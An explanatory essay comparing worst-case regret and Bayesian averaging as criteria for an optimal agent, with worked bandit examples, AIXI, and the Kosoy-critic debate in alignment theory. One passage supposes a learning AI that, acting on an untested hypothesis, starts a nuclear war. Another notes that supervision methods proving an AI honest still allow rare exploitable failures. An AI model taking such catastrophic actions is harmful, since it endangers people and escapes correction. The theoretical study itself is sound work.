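# Worst-case regret bounds and Bayesian averaging as definitions of an optimal agent

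## What do worst-case regret and Bayesian averaging each ask of an agent?

Decision theory and reinforcement learning both study agents that have to act before they know how their environment works. Such an agent picks an action, sees the result, and picks again. If it knew the environment's rules, it could calculate the best course of action. Without that knowledge, it has to choose a course that may be excellent under one set of rules and poor under another. So "optimal" has no single meaning until someone specifies how to combine performance across the possible sets of rules.

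The literature mostly uses one of two criteria to combine an agent's performance across the environments it might face. The worst-case criterion measures how far the agent falls short of the best achievable performance in each environment, and requires the largest shortfall to be small. Bayesian averaging assigns each environment a probability and requires the highest average performance. Most online learning theory uses the worst-case criterion, as does the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy in her learning-theoretic agenda. Bayesian averaging is the standard criterion in Bayesian decision theory and defines AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent.

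### Policies, environments and priors

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions and observations. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each of the agent's actions after any history. Together they determine the probability of every possible course of events. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird in front of three levers. The bird acts by stepping on a lever, then observes either seeds or no seeds. The environment is the hidden mechanism that decides how often each lever gives seeds. One possible policy is to step on the lever with the best record two times in three, and otherwise choose at random.

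A policy in this sense specifies in advance how the agent responds to any sequence of outcomes, so it already contains all the learning the agent will ever do. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that the number of such policies grows exponentially with the length of the problem, so the best one is usually infeasible to compute even when it is clearly defined.

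The hypothesis class is the set of environments that the theorist allows for. It might contain just two environments, every possible set of payout rates for three levers, or everything a computer program could simulate. A prior is a probability distribution over the hypothesis class, fixed before any observation. As observations come in, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that made them more likely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) notes that the agent doesn't need a new plan after each shift, because the policy with the best average under the prior is also best under the updated weights after any history it can reach.

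A measure of performance also needs a time frame. The simplest is a horizon T, the number of steps over which rewards are counted. Alternatively, the agent can run forever with discounting, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, for some γ slightly below 1, so that the total stays finite. Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that covers all but a fraction ε of the total weight. With ε = 0.01, this is 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 for γ = 0.999. Letting γ approach 1 therefore lengthens the time frame, just as increasing T does.

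### Regret and its average

Write U(π, μ) for the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and U⋆(μ) for the most that any policy can expect there. The regret of π in μ is the gap:

R(π, μ) = U⋆(μ) − U(π, μ)

The benchmark U⋆(μ) belongs to someone who knew μ from the start, so an agent that has to learn will nearly always have some regret somewhere. Its worst-case regret, also called frequentist regret, is the largest value of R(π, μ) as μ ranges over the hypothesis class. The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve:

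minimax regret = min over π of [ max over μ of R(π, μ) ]

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use this form to define how hard a problem is. They interpret the hypothesis class as what the learner knows beforehand. Proving an upper bound on the minimax value then requires exhibiting an algorithm, while proving a lower bound requires an argument that covers every algorithm.

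Bayesian regret replaces the maximum by an average. With prior weights β(μ),

L(π, β) = Σ β(μ) R(π, μ)

A Bayes-optimal policy is one that maximises prior-averaged expected reward, Σ β(μ) U(π, μ). Minimising Bayesian regret comes to exactly the same thing, and one line shows it:

L(π, β) = Σ β(μ) U⋆(μ) − Σ β(μ) U(π, μ)

The first sum does not depend on π, so minimizing the difference is the same as maximizing the second sum. A Bayesian can therefore use either regret or utility. A worst-case theorist has to choose between them, because the benchmark differs from one environment to the next and subtracting it can change which environment is the worst.

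Using the raw reward in the worst case gives a third criterion, easy to confuse with minimax regret. The maximin value is the best reward that a policy can guarantee against the worst environment:

maximin value = max over π of [ min over μ of U(π, μ) ]

### Three actions, two environments

Worst-case regret and Bayesian averaging can make different actions optimal even when an agent makes a single choice and has nothing to learn. Suppose the agent must choose once among A, B and C, and the hypothesis class has two members.

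| Action | Payoff in environment 1 | Payoff in environment 2 | Regret in 1 | Regret in 2 | Average payoff, even prior | Average payoff, prior 0.9 on environment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The best payoff is 10 in environment 1 and 8 in environment 2, and subtracting each row's payoffs from these gives the regrets. The Bayes-optimal choice depends on the prior. It is C under an even prior and A, by a wide margin, under a prior of 0.9 on environment 1. If p is the prior probability of environment 1, the agent should pick B when p is below 1/3, C when p is between 1/3 and 5/9, and A when p is above 5/9.

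Even a Bayes-optimal policy can have regret. Under the even prior, someone who knew the environment would average 9, so C, the Bayes-optimal policy, has a Bayesian regret of 3.5. This regret comes from not knowing the environment, and no policy can avoid it. A has a Bayesian regret of 4. Kleine Buening and colleagues split Bayesian regret into two parts, which for A are the unavoidable 3.5 and a further 0.5 from choosing worse than the prior allowed.

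The worst-case regrets of the pure actions are 8, 10 and 4, so C again looks best. But the agent can do a little better by randomising. Suppose it plays C with probability q and A otherwise. Its expected regret is 4q in environment 1 and 3q + 8(1 − q) in environment 2. The first rises with q and the second falls, and they meet at q = 8/9, where both equal 32/9, or about 3.56. No other mixture has a smaller maximum. A Bayesian never needs to toss a coin in this way, since for any fixed prior some deterministic policy is among the best. A worst-case agent often does, because the coin lets it spread its shortfall evenly over the environments. (At p = 5/9, where A and C tie, the lowest Bayesian regret is also 32/9, an equality that holds much more generally for the prior under which even the Bayes-optimal policy does worst.)

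Maximin value gives yet another answer. Action C alone guarantees 5, its yield in environment 2, where B yields more. Playing C with probability 8/9 and B with probability 1/9 raises the guarantee to 16/3, or about 5.33, in both environments. Minimax regret mixes C with A instead, because C misses the 10 available in environment 1, and maximin value doesn't count missed opportunities.

That indifference has odd effects. If every payoff in environment 1 falls by 5, all regrets and Bayesian rankings stay the same, but the maximin mixture changes from C with B to C with A (5/9 on C, 4/9 on A, for a guarantee of 25/9). If we instead keep the original payoffs and add a third environment in which every action has a payoff of 0, the maximin value drops to 0. Every action attains that value, so the criterion can't be used to choose between them. Regret in the new environment is 0 for every action,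 so the minimax-regret mixture doesn't change. Kleine Buening and colleagues work with regret because, if the score were raw utility, an opponent allowed to choose the environment would pick one where all rewards are zero.

### Wald and Savage

Both criteria come from statistics. Abraham Wald began developing statistical decision theory in the early 1940s (Manski, 2019) and presented its mature form in the book *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). In that book, a statistician faces an unknown distribution, knows only that it belongs to a given class, and must choose a rule for when to stop gathering data and what to conclude. A rule's risk under a distribution is the expected loss from a wrong conclusion plus the expected cost of the observations. A "Bayes solution" minimises the average risk under an a priori distribution, and a "minimax solution" minimises the maximum risk.

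Wald wrote that in many statistical problems one cannot assume that an a priori distribution exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. He considered minimax a reasonable approach in such cases. He studied Bayes solutions mainly as a mathematical tool because, under fairly weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes solution there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well in every possible state of nature and better in at least one. He also treated the statistical problem as a zero-sum game between the statistician and nature, and most later theorems linking the two criteria build on that formulation.

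Decision theorists usually credit minimax regret to Leonard Savage, who discussed Wald's theory in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951). Minimax regret applies the minimax rule to the shortfall from the best available action, whereas a literal reading of Wald would apply it to income with the sign reversed. Savage also helped establish the Bayesian tradition three years later with *The Foundations of Statistics*, which became the standard axiomatic case for maximising expected utility under a subjective prior.

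### Regret over time

Regret for a single choice is one number, but when an agent acts many times, we want to know how that number grows. This is usually studied in bandit environments, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In a bandit environment, the reward depends only on the current action, and each lever pays according to a fixed probability.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers in one of two environments. In the first, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the right lever with probability 0.4. In the second, these probabilities are swapped. Each pull of the worse lever therefore earns 0.2 less in expectation than a pull of the better one. Over 10,000 steps, a policy of always pulling left has no regret in the first environment and a regret of 2,000 in the second. Its regret in the second environment grows linearly, by 0.2 per step,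 because the agent never learns.

Now suppose the agent pulls each lever N times and then stays with whichever gave more reward. The N pulls of the worse lever add 0.2N to the expected regret. The chance of settling on the wrong lever is at most e^(−0.04N), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their true values. With N = 200, the trial phase adds 40 to the expected regret, and the chance of a wrong choice is about 1 in 3,000, which adds less than 1. The total is about 41, whichever environment is the true one. N only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon, so the regret per step shrinks towards zero as the horizon lengthens.

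The example is easy because the agent knows that the gap between the levers is 0.2. If the hypothesis class contains every pair of payout rates, the gap might be tiny, and then 200 pulls are too few to tell which lever is better. Foster and Rakhlin give the rates for this harder problem with A levers. A policy called ε-greedy mostly pulls the lever with the best record and explores at random a small fraction of the time. Its regret grows at most like A^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. A better policy, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds to each lever's average a margin that shrinks as the lever is pulled more, and always pulls the lever with the highest sum. If that lever is good, the agent loses little, and if its margin was too large, the pull shrinks it. UCB's regret grows like √(AT), again up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can beat √(AT) on every instance, roughly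 because a gap of about 1/√T is too small to detect reliably in T steps but large enough to add about √T to the regret over those steps.

If we ignore constants and logarithms, two levers and 10,000 steps give a regret of about 585 at the first rate and 141 at the second. At a million steps, the figures are about 12,600 and 1,414. Both totals keep rising, but regret per step falls, from 0.014 to 0.0014 for UCB. Regret is called sublinear when regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows, and the exponent on T determines how quickly this happens.

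Bounds on Bayesian regret have much the same form as worst-case bounds. Posterior sampling, for example, pulls each lever with its current probability of being the best one, and Foster and Rakhlin give a bound of √(AT log A) on its average regret for any prior the agent knows. This bound covers the average over machines drawn from the prior, so regret on a particular machine may be higher, whereas the worst-case bound for UCB holds for the machine the agent actually faces.

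A hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each horizon or discount factor, has normalised regret (regret per step, or its discounted counterpart) that goes to zero, however slowly, in every environment in the class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* sketches why classes of bandits are learnable: an agent can play the action that has done best on average while trying the others at a decreasing rate, and by the law of large numbers its estimates of their average rewards become accurate. Some classes are not learnable because they contain traps, states that permanently rule out near-optimal performance once the agent has entered them. Even in a learnable class, convergence may be fast in one environment and extremely slow in another. A bound like √(AT) is a stronger result because the same rate applies to the entire class.

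Sample complexity is a requirement on the number of steps rather than on behaviour in the limit. In Leike's version, a learning algorithm has sample complexity C(ε, δ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it falls more than ε short of the best policy on at most C(ε, δ) steps. For the two levers with the known gap of 0.2, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 116 pulls of each are enough to pick the better one with 99 per cent confidence. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the requirement, to 461.

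### AIXI

The Bayesian criterion has its most ambitious application in AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a model of a universally intelligent agent. Its hypothesis class is, in essence, every environment that a computer program could simulate. Its prior favours simplicity: an environment ν gets weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces ν, so an environment whose program needs ten more bits counts for 1,024 times less. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior, the π that maximises

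Σ 2^(−K(ν)) U(π, ν)

*Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes out the same maximisation step by step. For each possible action, the agent averages over what it might observe next, assumes that it will then take the best available action, averages again, and continues to the end of its lifetime. No computer can carry this out, because K is incomputable and the sum runs over infinitely many programs. The definition also doesn't specify a universal Turing machine (loosely, a programming language), although program length depends on that choice and Leike observes that some choices are bad. AIXI is still used as a reference point, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence. By construction, no policy has a higher average reward under AIXI's own prior, but the definition sets no separate limit on AIXI's regret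 in any single environment.

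## Why do alignment theorists disagree about which one defines a good agent?

AIXI has no guaranteed limit on its regret in any single environment, which Vanessa Kosoy regards as a serious gap. Her learning-theoretic agenda, first published in 2018, aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let someone prove an AI design is aligned, given assumptions that can be checked separately. The updated version, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), starts from AIXI and goes through its problems. The first two are that no computer can run it and that it lacks what she calls frequentist guarantees, which would ensure that an agent converges to optimal behaviour in each environment of some class.

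Guaranteeing vanishing regret in every environment is a weaker demand than minimax regret. Many policies can meet it, whereas minimax regret picks out the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Because of this difference, one of the best-known objections to minimax regret has much less force against Kosoy's version.

Other alignment theorists think that a good prior is enough to define a good agent. AIXI starts from one, and so does the work on natural latents, which is about when agents with different models of the world must share concepts. In 2018, a critic commenting on Kosoy's agenda argued for something closer to AIXI.

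### Kosoy's case for a guarantee in each environment

Kosoy's main argument rests on a definition of learning, in which an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. In the earlier example with two levers, a machine built to always pull the left lever hasn't learned that the left lever is better, even when it is, because it would do the same if the right lever were better. An agent that can learn which lever is better ends up pulling the better one in each environment. If we accept this definition, a theory of learning has to provide guarantees for each environment.

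Such a theory also covers how much data an agent needs. If we want an AI to learn human values by observing people, we need to know whether the observations contain enough information and whether the AI can learn from them in a practical amount of time. An average can understate the data needed. Someone who thinks the gap between the levers is 0.2 with probability 0.9 and 0.1 with probability 0.1 would expect to need about 150 pulls of each to tell them apart with 99 per cent confidence, but would need 461 if the gap is 0.1.

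Kosoy also points out that we live in one universe. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over a large ensemble of possible universes, and it's unclear to her why that should make it do especially well in ours. A Bayesian can answer that the ensemble represents the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, and nobody has to believe that the other universes exist. If the prior captures everything the agent knows, maximising the average is the best it can do with that knowledge. I think this answer justifies the agent's choice. It doesn't tell an engineer how the agent will perform once switched on, unless the engineer has a separate reason to trust the prior.

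Finally, Kosoy points out that evolution selected our ancestors for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet their descendants write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some underlying guarantee that holds well outside the setting that produced them. It is only a hint, because we know of one such species and judge its success mostly by tasks that people chose.

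### The reply that evolution can select the prior

The critic in the 2018 thread didn't think human success required a guarantee of doing well across a broad class of environments. Suppose there is a simple algorithm, something like AIXI but able to reason about itself as part of the world, that takes a prior as input, and that an animal running it with some simple prior does well in our world. Evolution tries many priors, so it may well find that one. The animal would then be effective here, even though it would be an agent that does well only on average under its prior.

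Kosoy replied that if an agent's success in our world is just a coincidence, the formalism hasn't fully captured intelligence. People who worry about a hostile superintelligence fear that it would very probably kill us in this universe, which is a much more pressing concern than an agent that is dangerous on average over a collection of hypothetical universes.

The critic responded that selection removes the coincidence. Selection explains why evolved agents have good priors if good simple priors exist, so the disagreement narrowed to why a simple prior that works in our universe should exist at all. The thread's partial answer was that an agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing physics, if physics is simple. No similar argument covers agents with limited computing power, which are the only agents that evolution or engineers can build.

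According to Kosoy, a prior produced by evolution should be simple, because evolution would otherwise have trouble finding it, and it should give high probability to the true environment. It should also be approximately learnable, because an agent could otherwise assign the truth a high probability and still perform badly. This last requirement makes a performance guarantee a condition on the prior. Her opponent could accept the first two properties and consider learnability desirable but not necessary, and most of their remaining disagreement seems to me to be about learnability.

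She also had a computational argument. Exact Bayes-optimality is intractable even for a few small environments, so a practical theory can only approximate it. In 2018 she thought this was feasible only for certain learnable classes, but she had no proof. By 2023 she could report that polynomial-time methods exist for some priors over environments with few states and no traps, but that approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard once traps are allowed, even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses. (Computer scientists expect no efficient general algorithm for NP-hard problems.) These results suggest that the cases in which a real machine could get near Bayes-optimality overlap heavily with those in which regret bounds are available, though they don't show that Bayes-optimality is the wrong ideal.

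### Bayesian paranoia

Kosoy objects that relying on a prior can lead to what she calls "Bayesian paranoia". For example, an agent might find it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, because this hypothesis is fairly simple and a prior that favours simplicity gives it some weight. The agent then never lifts its arm, so it never finds out that nothing would have happened.

Even a small probability of hell is enough to stop the agent from using its arm. In an invented example, using the arm earns a reward of 1 per step if it's harmless, and hell gives −1,000 per step for ever. If the agent assigns hell a probability of 1 per cent, lifting the arm has an expected value of 0.99 − 10, or about −9 per step. The agent therefore keeps its arm still, gets no evidence about whether lifting it leads to hell, and still assigns hell a probability of 1 per cent a million steps later.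 Any probability above 1 in 1,001 has the same effect. The agent makes no mistake by its own standard, since keeping still is the best policy under that prior.

But switching to worst-case regret doesn't fix the paranoia. If both hypotheses stay in the class, an agent that never lifts its arm has a regret of 1 per step in the harmless environment, and one that lifts it straight away has a regret of 1,000 per step in the other. The minimax agent balances the two by lifting its arm with a probability of 1 in 1,001, which makes it almost as timid as the Bayesian agent. A reason to leave the hell hypothesis out of the class, or to give it a tiny weight, would help, but it has to come from outside the optimality criterion.

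Kosoy proposes a degree of optimism. She suspects that some optimism is part of our intuitive notion of rationality, and she thinks it has a good track record. The scientists who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. As far as she knew, nobody seriously worried that a physics experiment might destroy the world until the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, except perhaps Edward Teller, who worried during the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In both cases people already understood enough to name a specific danger. She added that this is no reason to ignore existential risks.

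I find the track record less persuasive than she does because of a selection effect: if a civilisation's early experiments had destroyed it, nobody would be left to write its history.

In the same thread she sketched how to build optimism into a prior. Start with an unbiased prior ξ₀ and look for a prior ξ that satisfies

ξ(μ) ∝ ξ₀(μ) · e^(−β R(π, μ))

where π is the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ itself and β sets the degree of optimism. (Her version perturbs π slightly, to allow for errors and random exploration.) The exponential shrinks the weight of any environment in which the agent would have high regret. This is nearly the reverse of a least favourable prior, which makes regret as large as possible for an agent that responds to it optimally.

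The equation can make an agent nearly certain of something it has no evidence for. Suppose there are two buttons, one good and one bad, where pressing the bad one gives a regret of 1, ξ₀ gives each arrangement a probability of one half, and β is 5. An agent that plans to press button A has a regret of 0 if A is the good button and 1 if B is, so the equation multiplies the second arrangement's weight by e^(−5), or about 0.007. The agent is now 99.3 per cent sure that A is good, which makes pressing A the Bayes-optimal policy, as required. The equation also has a solution in which the agent plans to press B and is just as sure that B is good.

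The critic called the proposal a hack for roughly this reason. An agent with such a prior assumes that our world is forgiving in some general, magical way, when it should work out the specific ways in which it is. The critic's examples were that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and act locally, that the effects of most actions fade, and that small things often behave like big ones, which lets us experiment on a small scale first. Kosoy found these principles reasonable overall, and noted that several of them amount to assuming that the environment is effectively reversible as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power to it.

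That qualification matters a lot when the agent is a powerful AI, and it was the critic's main safety worry. Suppose an agent that uses posterior sampling gives a 5 per cent probability to nuclear war being beneficial. In each learning episode, it would have a 5 per cent chance of acting on that hypothesis and starting a war. If its beliefs didn't change, it would more likely than not start one within 14 episodes. Kosoy expected the agent to discard the pro-war hypothesis before acting on it, because its initial peaceful policy would be losing value quickly if the hypothesis were true. She hadn't proved this, but suggested that someone might be able to formalise it.

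The critic concluded that no algorithm guaranteed to become optimal in the long run will be useful and also have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes. On this view, guarantees of long-run optimality suit bounded problems, but not steering a civilisation. Kosoy's side concedes part of the point. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the treatment of possible traps a big open question for both classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism, the framework Kosoy developed with Alex Appel for cases in which no hypothesis is exactly true.

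### Sensitivity to options that nobody takes

Decision theorists also criticize minimax regret for a reason unrelated to learning. In *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954), the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that removing an option the agent wouldn't have chosen can change which of the remaining options it chooses.

The earlier table of three actions is an example, because removing an action that the minimax-regret agent never plays makes it four times as likely to play A. With all three actions available, the agent plays A with probability 1/9, C with probability 8/9 and B never. Removing B lowers the best available payoff in environment 2 from 8 to 5, so the regrets in environments 1 and 2 become 0 and 5 for A, and 4 and 0 for C. The agent now minimizes its worst-case expected regret by playing A with probability 4/9, which makes its expected regret equal in the two environments.

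If B stays available and its payoff in environment 2 rises from 5 to 9, the weight on C increases steadily from 5/9 to 1, even though B is never used. A Bayesian's ranking of A and C depends only on the prior and on the payoffs of A and C, so B's payoff doesn't affect it.

For an agent that can't randomise, the change can be a complete reversal. Given only A and C, it picks C, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 5 for A. Adding a third action, D, which pays 12 in environment 1 and −20 in environment 2, raises the benchmark in environment 1, so the largest regret is now 5 for A, 6 for C and 25 for D. The agent therefore switches from C to A, even though it rejects D. This is much like a diner switching from fish to chicken after hearing that the kitchen also has lobster.

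One reply from defenders of minimax regret is to dispute that the extra option is irrelevant. John Milnor showed in *Games Against Nature* (1954) that minimax regret satisfies a weaker version of Chernoff's condition, in which adding an option leaves the ranking of the old ones unchanged as long as there is no environment where the new option beats all the old ones. In the table, C isn't the best action in either environment, so adding or removing it doesn't affect how A compares with B. B and D do matter, because each changes what the agent could have had. An agent that cares about missed opportunities should presumably respond when one disappears.

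In *Actualist Rationality* (2011), the economist Charles Manski questions why a decision rule should have to choose consistently across different sets of options. He argues that a decision-maker wants to make a reasonable choice from the options actually available, and he sees no reason for someone facing a real choice to care how the same rule would behave with other options. He accepts expected-utility maximisation as one reasonable rule, but gives it no special status.

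A third answer is that the minimax choice usually agrees with some Bayesian's choice, because of results like Wald's complete class theorem. In both versions of the table (with and without B), a Bayesian who gives environment 1 a probability of 5/9 is indifferent between A and C, so either mixture is optimal for that Bayesian, and deleting B only moves the agent from one to the other.

This third answer covers the option the agent picks, but not how it ranks the rest. If we add 0.1 to both payoffs of A and of C and put these improved versions on the menu alongside the originals, the old mixture of A and C has a worst-case regret of about 3.66. Improved C has 4 and improved A has 7.9, so the rule ranks the old mixture above both. No expected-utility maximiser could rank them this way, whatever its prior, because the mixture's expected payoff is an average of A's and C's, and at least one of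 the improved versions must have an expected payoff above that average.

I think Chernoff's objection affects Kosoy's position less than one might expect. The objection applies to a rule that picks one policy by comparing worst cases, while Kosoy only requires that a policy have vanishing regret in every environment. If a policy meets that standard and someone removes an option it never uses, the benchmark U⋆(μ) can only fall or stay the same. The policy's regret therefore can't rise, and the guarantee still holds.

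In learning theory, adding options still raises worst-case regret. The best worst-case regret for bandits grows as √(AT), where A is the number of levers and T is the number of rounds, so going from two levers to eight doubles it, even if all six new levers turn out to be worthless. A Bayesian who is sure in advance that the new levers are worthless ignores them, which adds no regret if the belief is right but may prevent the agent from ever discovering that it is wrong.

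### Shared ground

Kosoy accepts expected utility, so the dispute is not simply between people who accept it and people who reject it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she lists it under "Nonproblem". She treats coherence theorems, such as those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, as real evidence for it, because they derive a narrow mathematical result from a few natural assumptions. She never considered the theorems watertight proofs, so she thinks critics who attack individual assumptions miss the point. She gives more weight to the theories that use expected utility successfully, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning.

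She also uses Bayesian regret as a test. In a later discussion of her work, she claimed that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She believes that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, passes this test, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate at which the regret vanishes. The test measures only performance, so an algorithm can pass without storing a list of hypotheses or applying Bayes' rule.

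That claim depends on which priors count as "natural." The machine that always pulls the left lever has no Bayesian regret under a prior that is certain the left lever is better. Without some restriction on the prior, nearly any algorithm would count as reasonable for some set of beliefs. Kosoy's critic also faced the problem of choosing a prior, since an agent with a fixed prior is only as good as that prior, and the critic admitted that specifying the right one directly seems hard. The critic thought learning theory might well help people choose a prior or find a non-Bayesian algorithm that works in our world, but didn't expect it to produce, by itself, an algorithm that anyone would be happy to trust with big decisions.

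One can also judge the two traditions by what they have produced. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on an online forum, one participant credits frequentist statistics with bandit algorithms and the bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty without a prior, and declares an absolute frequentist victory in machine learning. This is evidence about which methods have been useful to practitioners with limited time and computing power, but I'm not sure how much we can learn from it about ideal agents. Bandit problems don't clearly favor frequentism either, since posterior sampling, a Bayesian algorithm, works well on them.

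By 2025 some of the argument had moved to whether either kind of theory would matter for the systems that companies were building. One researcher doubted that learning results for environments without traps were relevant to making a language-model agent safe, and didn't expect explicitly Bayesian methods to compete with huge neural networks at predicting text any time soon. Kosoy answered that she didn't usually see safer language-model agents as a viable route to aligned AI, and that researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which routes are promising. She compared such a theory to information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems. She thought it unlikely that any method would noticeably reduce the risk within two years, but thought there were probably more than fifteen years left.

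*Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that training a system online, on the situations it meets, gives only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors can still occur. Some proposed methods for supervising advanced AI come with a proof that the system will be honest in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the system makes a million decisions, that allows 100 failures, and an attacker who can choose the inputs may be able to cause them deliberately.

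The average in this warning is taken over cases, not over environments as in a Bayesian average. A worst-case regret bound covers every environment in the class, but it adds up losses over time, so it can permit serious mistakes if they are rare. Ruling out even a single catastrophic action requires a stronger criterion than either of the two in this debate.

On the Bayesian side, AISI wants a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows both Bayes-optimal planning and the calculation of Bayesian regret in time polynomial in the description length. Kosoy's agenda also needs such a prior, and AISI cites her work on possible hypothesis languages as a starting point. AISI's stated aim is guarantees for agents that can run on real hardware.

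## When do the worst case and the average have the same best value?

People who disagree about which criterion defines a good agent can still agree about how hard a problem is. For many hypothesis classes, the minimax regret equals the Bayesian regret of the best policy under the least favourable prior, which is the prior under which even the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest Bayesian regret:

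min over π of [ max over μ of R(π, μ) ] = max over β of [ min over π of L(π, β) ]

On the left side of the equation, the agent commits to a policy and then faces the worst environment for it. On the right side, the agent knows the prior, which is the hardest possible one, and responds to it optimally. The equality is a case of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for two-player games in 1928. It means that a bound on one criterion's best value also holds for the other's, with the same rate and constants. But the policies that achieve these two values can be very different.

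### A game against nature

The proof uses Wald's game against nature, in which the agent picks a policy and nature picks an environment. The agent's regret is its loss and nature's gain. Neither sees the other's choice, and both may choose at random. If nature randomises, its strategy is a probability distribution over environments, which is a prior.

In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, Min and Russo (2023) write this game as a table with a row for every deterministic policy, a column for every environment and a regret in each cell. With two levers, two possible outcomes and ten steps, their bound on the number of rows is 2^1024, which has 309 digits. But the table is finite, and the expected regret is linear in the probabilities that each player puts on its options, so von Neumann's theorem applies.

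One direction of the equality follows directly from the definitions. A policy's worst regret is at least as large as its average regret under any prior, so the minimax regret can't be lower than the Bayesian regret of the best policy for that prior. Researchers use this inequality to prove lower bounds by picking a prior over hard environments and showing that no policy does well on average.

For the other half, let V be the minimax regret, and represent each randomised policy by a list of its regrets in each environment. These lists form a convex set, because mixing two policies averages their lists. No policy has a regret below V in every environment, so the set doesn't overlap the region where every entry is below V, and a flat surface can separate the two. The surface's slope gives each environment a nonnegative weight, and scaling the weights to add up to 1 makes them a prior. Every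 policy's list lies on the surface or on the opposite side from that region, so its Bayesian regret under this prior is at least V.

In the earlier table, if p is the prior probability of environment 1, the Bayesian regrets are 8(1 − p) for action A, 10p for B and 3 + p for C. The lowest of the three rises with p until p = 5/9, where the lines for A and C cross, and then falls. At the crossing, A and C both have a Bayesian regret of 32/9, and B has 50/9. The least favourable prior therefore puts probability 5/9 on environment 1. The regret of 32/9 equals the minimax regret found earlier, which the agent achieves by playing C with probability 8/9 and A otherwise.

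The equality fails if the agent can't randomise. The best single action is C, with a worst-case regret of 4, but the Bayes-optimal regret is at most 32/9 under any prior.

The two values can also differ when there are infinitely many environments and actions. Suppose there is one environment for each whole number n, and environment n gives a reward of 1 if the agent names a number of at least n, and 0 otherwise. For any prior, the agent can make its Bayesian regret as close to 0 as it likes by naming a large enough number, because n is then very unlikely to exceed it. But for any policy, even a randomised one, there is an environment whose n almost certainly exceeds the number named. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of 1, and the gap between the two values is as large as it can be.

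*Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions that exclude such cases. The set of environment parameters must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded), regret must be bounded, and each policy's regret must vary continuously with the parameters. Levers with payout rates anywhere from 0 to 1 meet these conditions over a finite horizon. The paper's theorem also covers continuous states and actions, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues had proved the equality for finitely many environments, states and actions, with a known reward function and a finite horizon.

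The equality also requires regret to be linear in the prior, and whether it is depends on the benchmark. Suppose we measured the agent's shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy for nature's prior, instead of from the best policy for the true environment. An agent that knows the prior would then have no shortfall, so the right-hand side would always be 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the left-hand side would be positive whenever two environments have no optimal policy in common. In the table, the left-hand side would be 32/9 and the right-hand side would be 0.

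They left open whether the equality holds when nature may use only a restricted infinite family of priors, such as products of Dirichlet distributions, a common choice for unknown transition probabilities. Averaging two priors in that family usually gives one outside it, so the family isn't convex and the usual proof doesn't apply. Bongole and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the question, because it assumes nature can use any distribution over the parameters.

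### Equal values, different policies

At p = 5/9, action A, action C and every mixture of them are Bayes-optimal, but exactly one mixture minimizes worst-case regret. Action A alone has a regret of 8 in environment 2, more than twice the minimax value.

When the two values are equal, every minimax policy is Bayes-optimal under the least favourable prior, because its average regret there can't exceed its maximum. But a policy that is Bayes-optimal under that prior need not be minimax, as Kleine Buening and colleagues stress. With finitely many policies, the graph of Bayes-optimal regret against the prior consists of straight pieces, one for each policy that is best somewhere. The peak is typically a corner where two or more pieces meet, and the minimax policy is a mixture of the corresponding policies. Near such a corner, a tiny error in the prior can change the agent's behaviour. Rounding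 5/9 up to 0.56 makes A the only Bayes-optimal action, while rounding it down to 0.55 makes C the only one.

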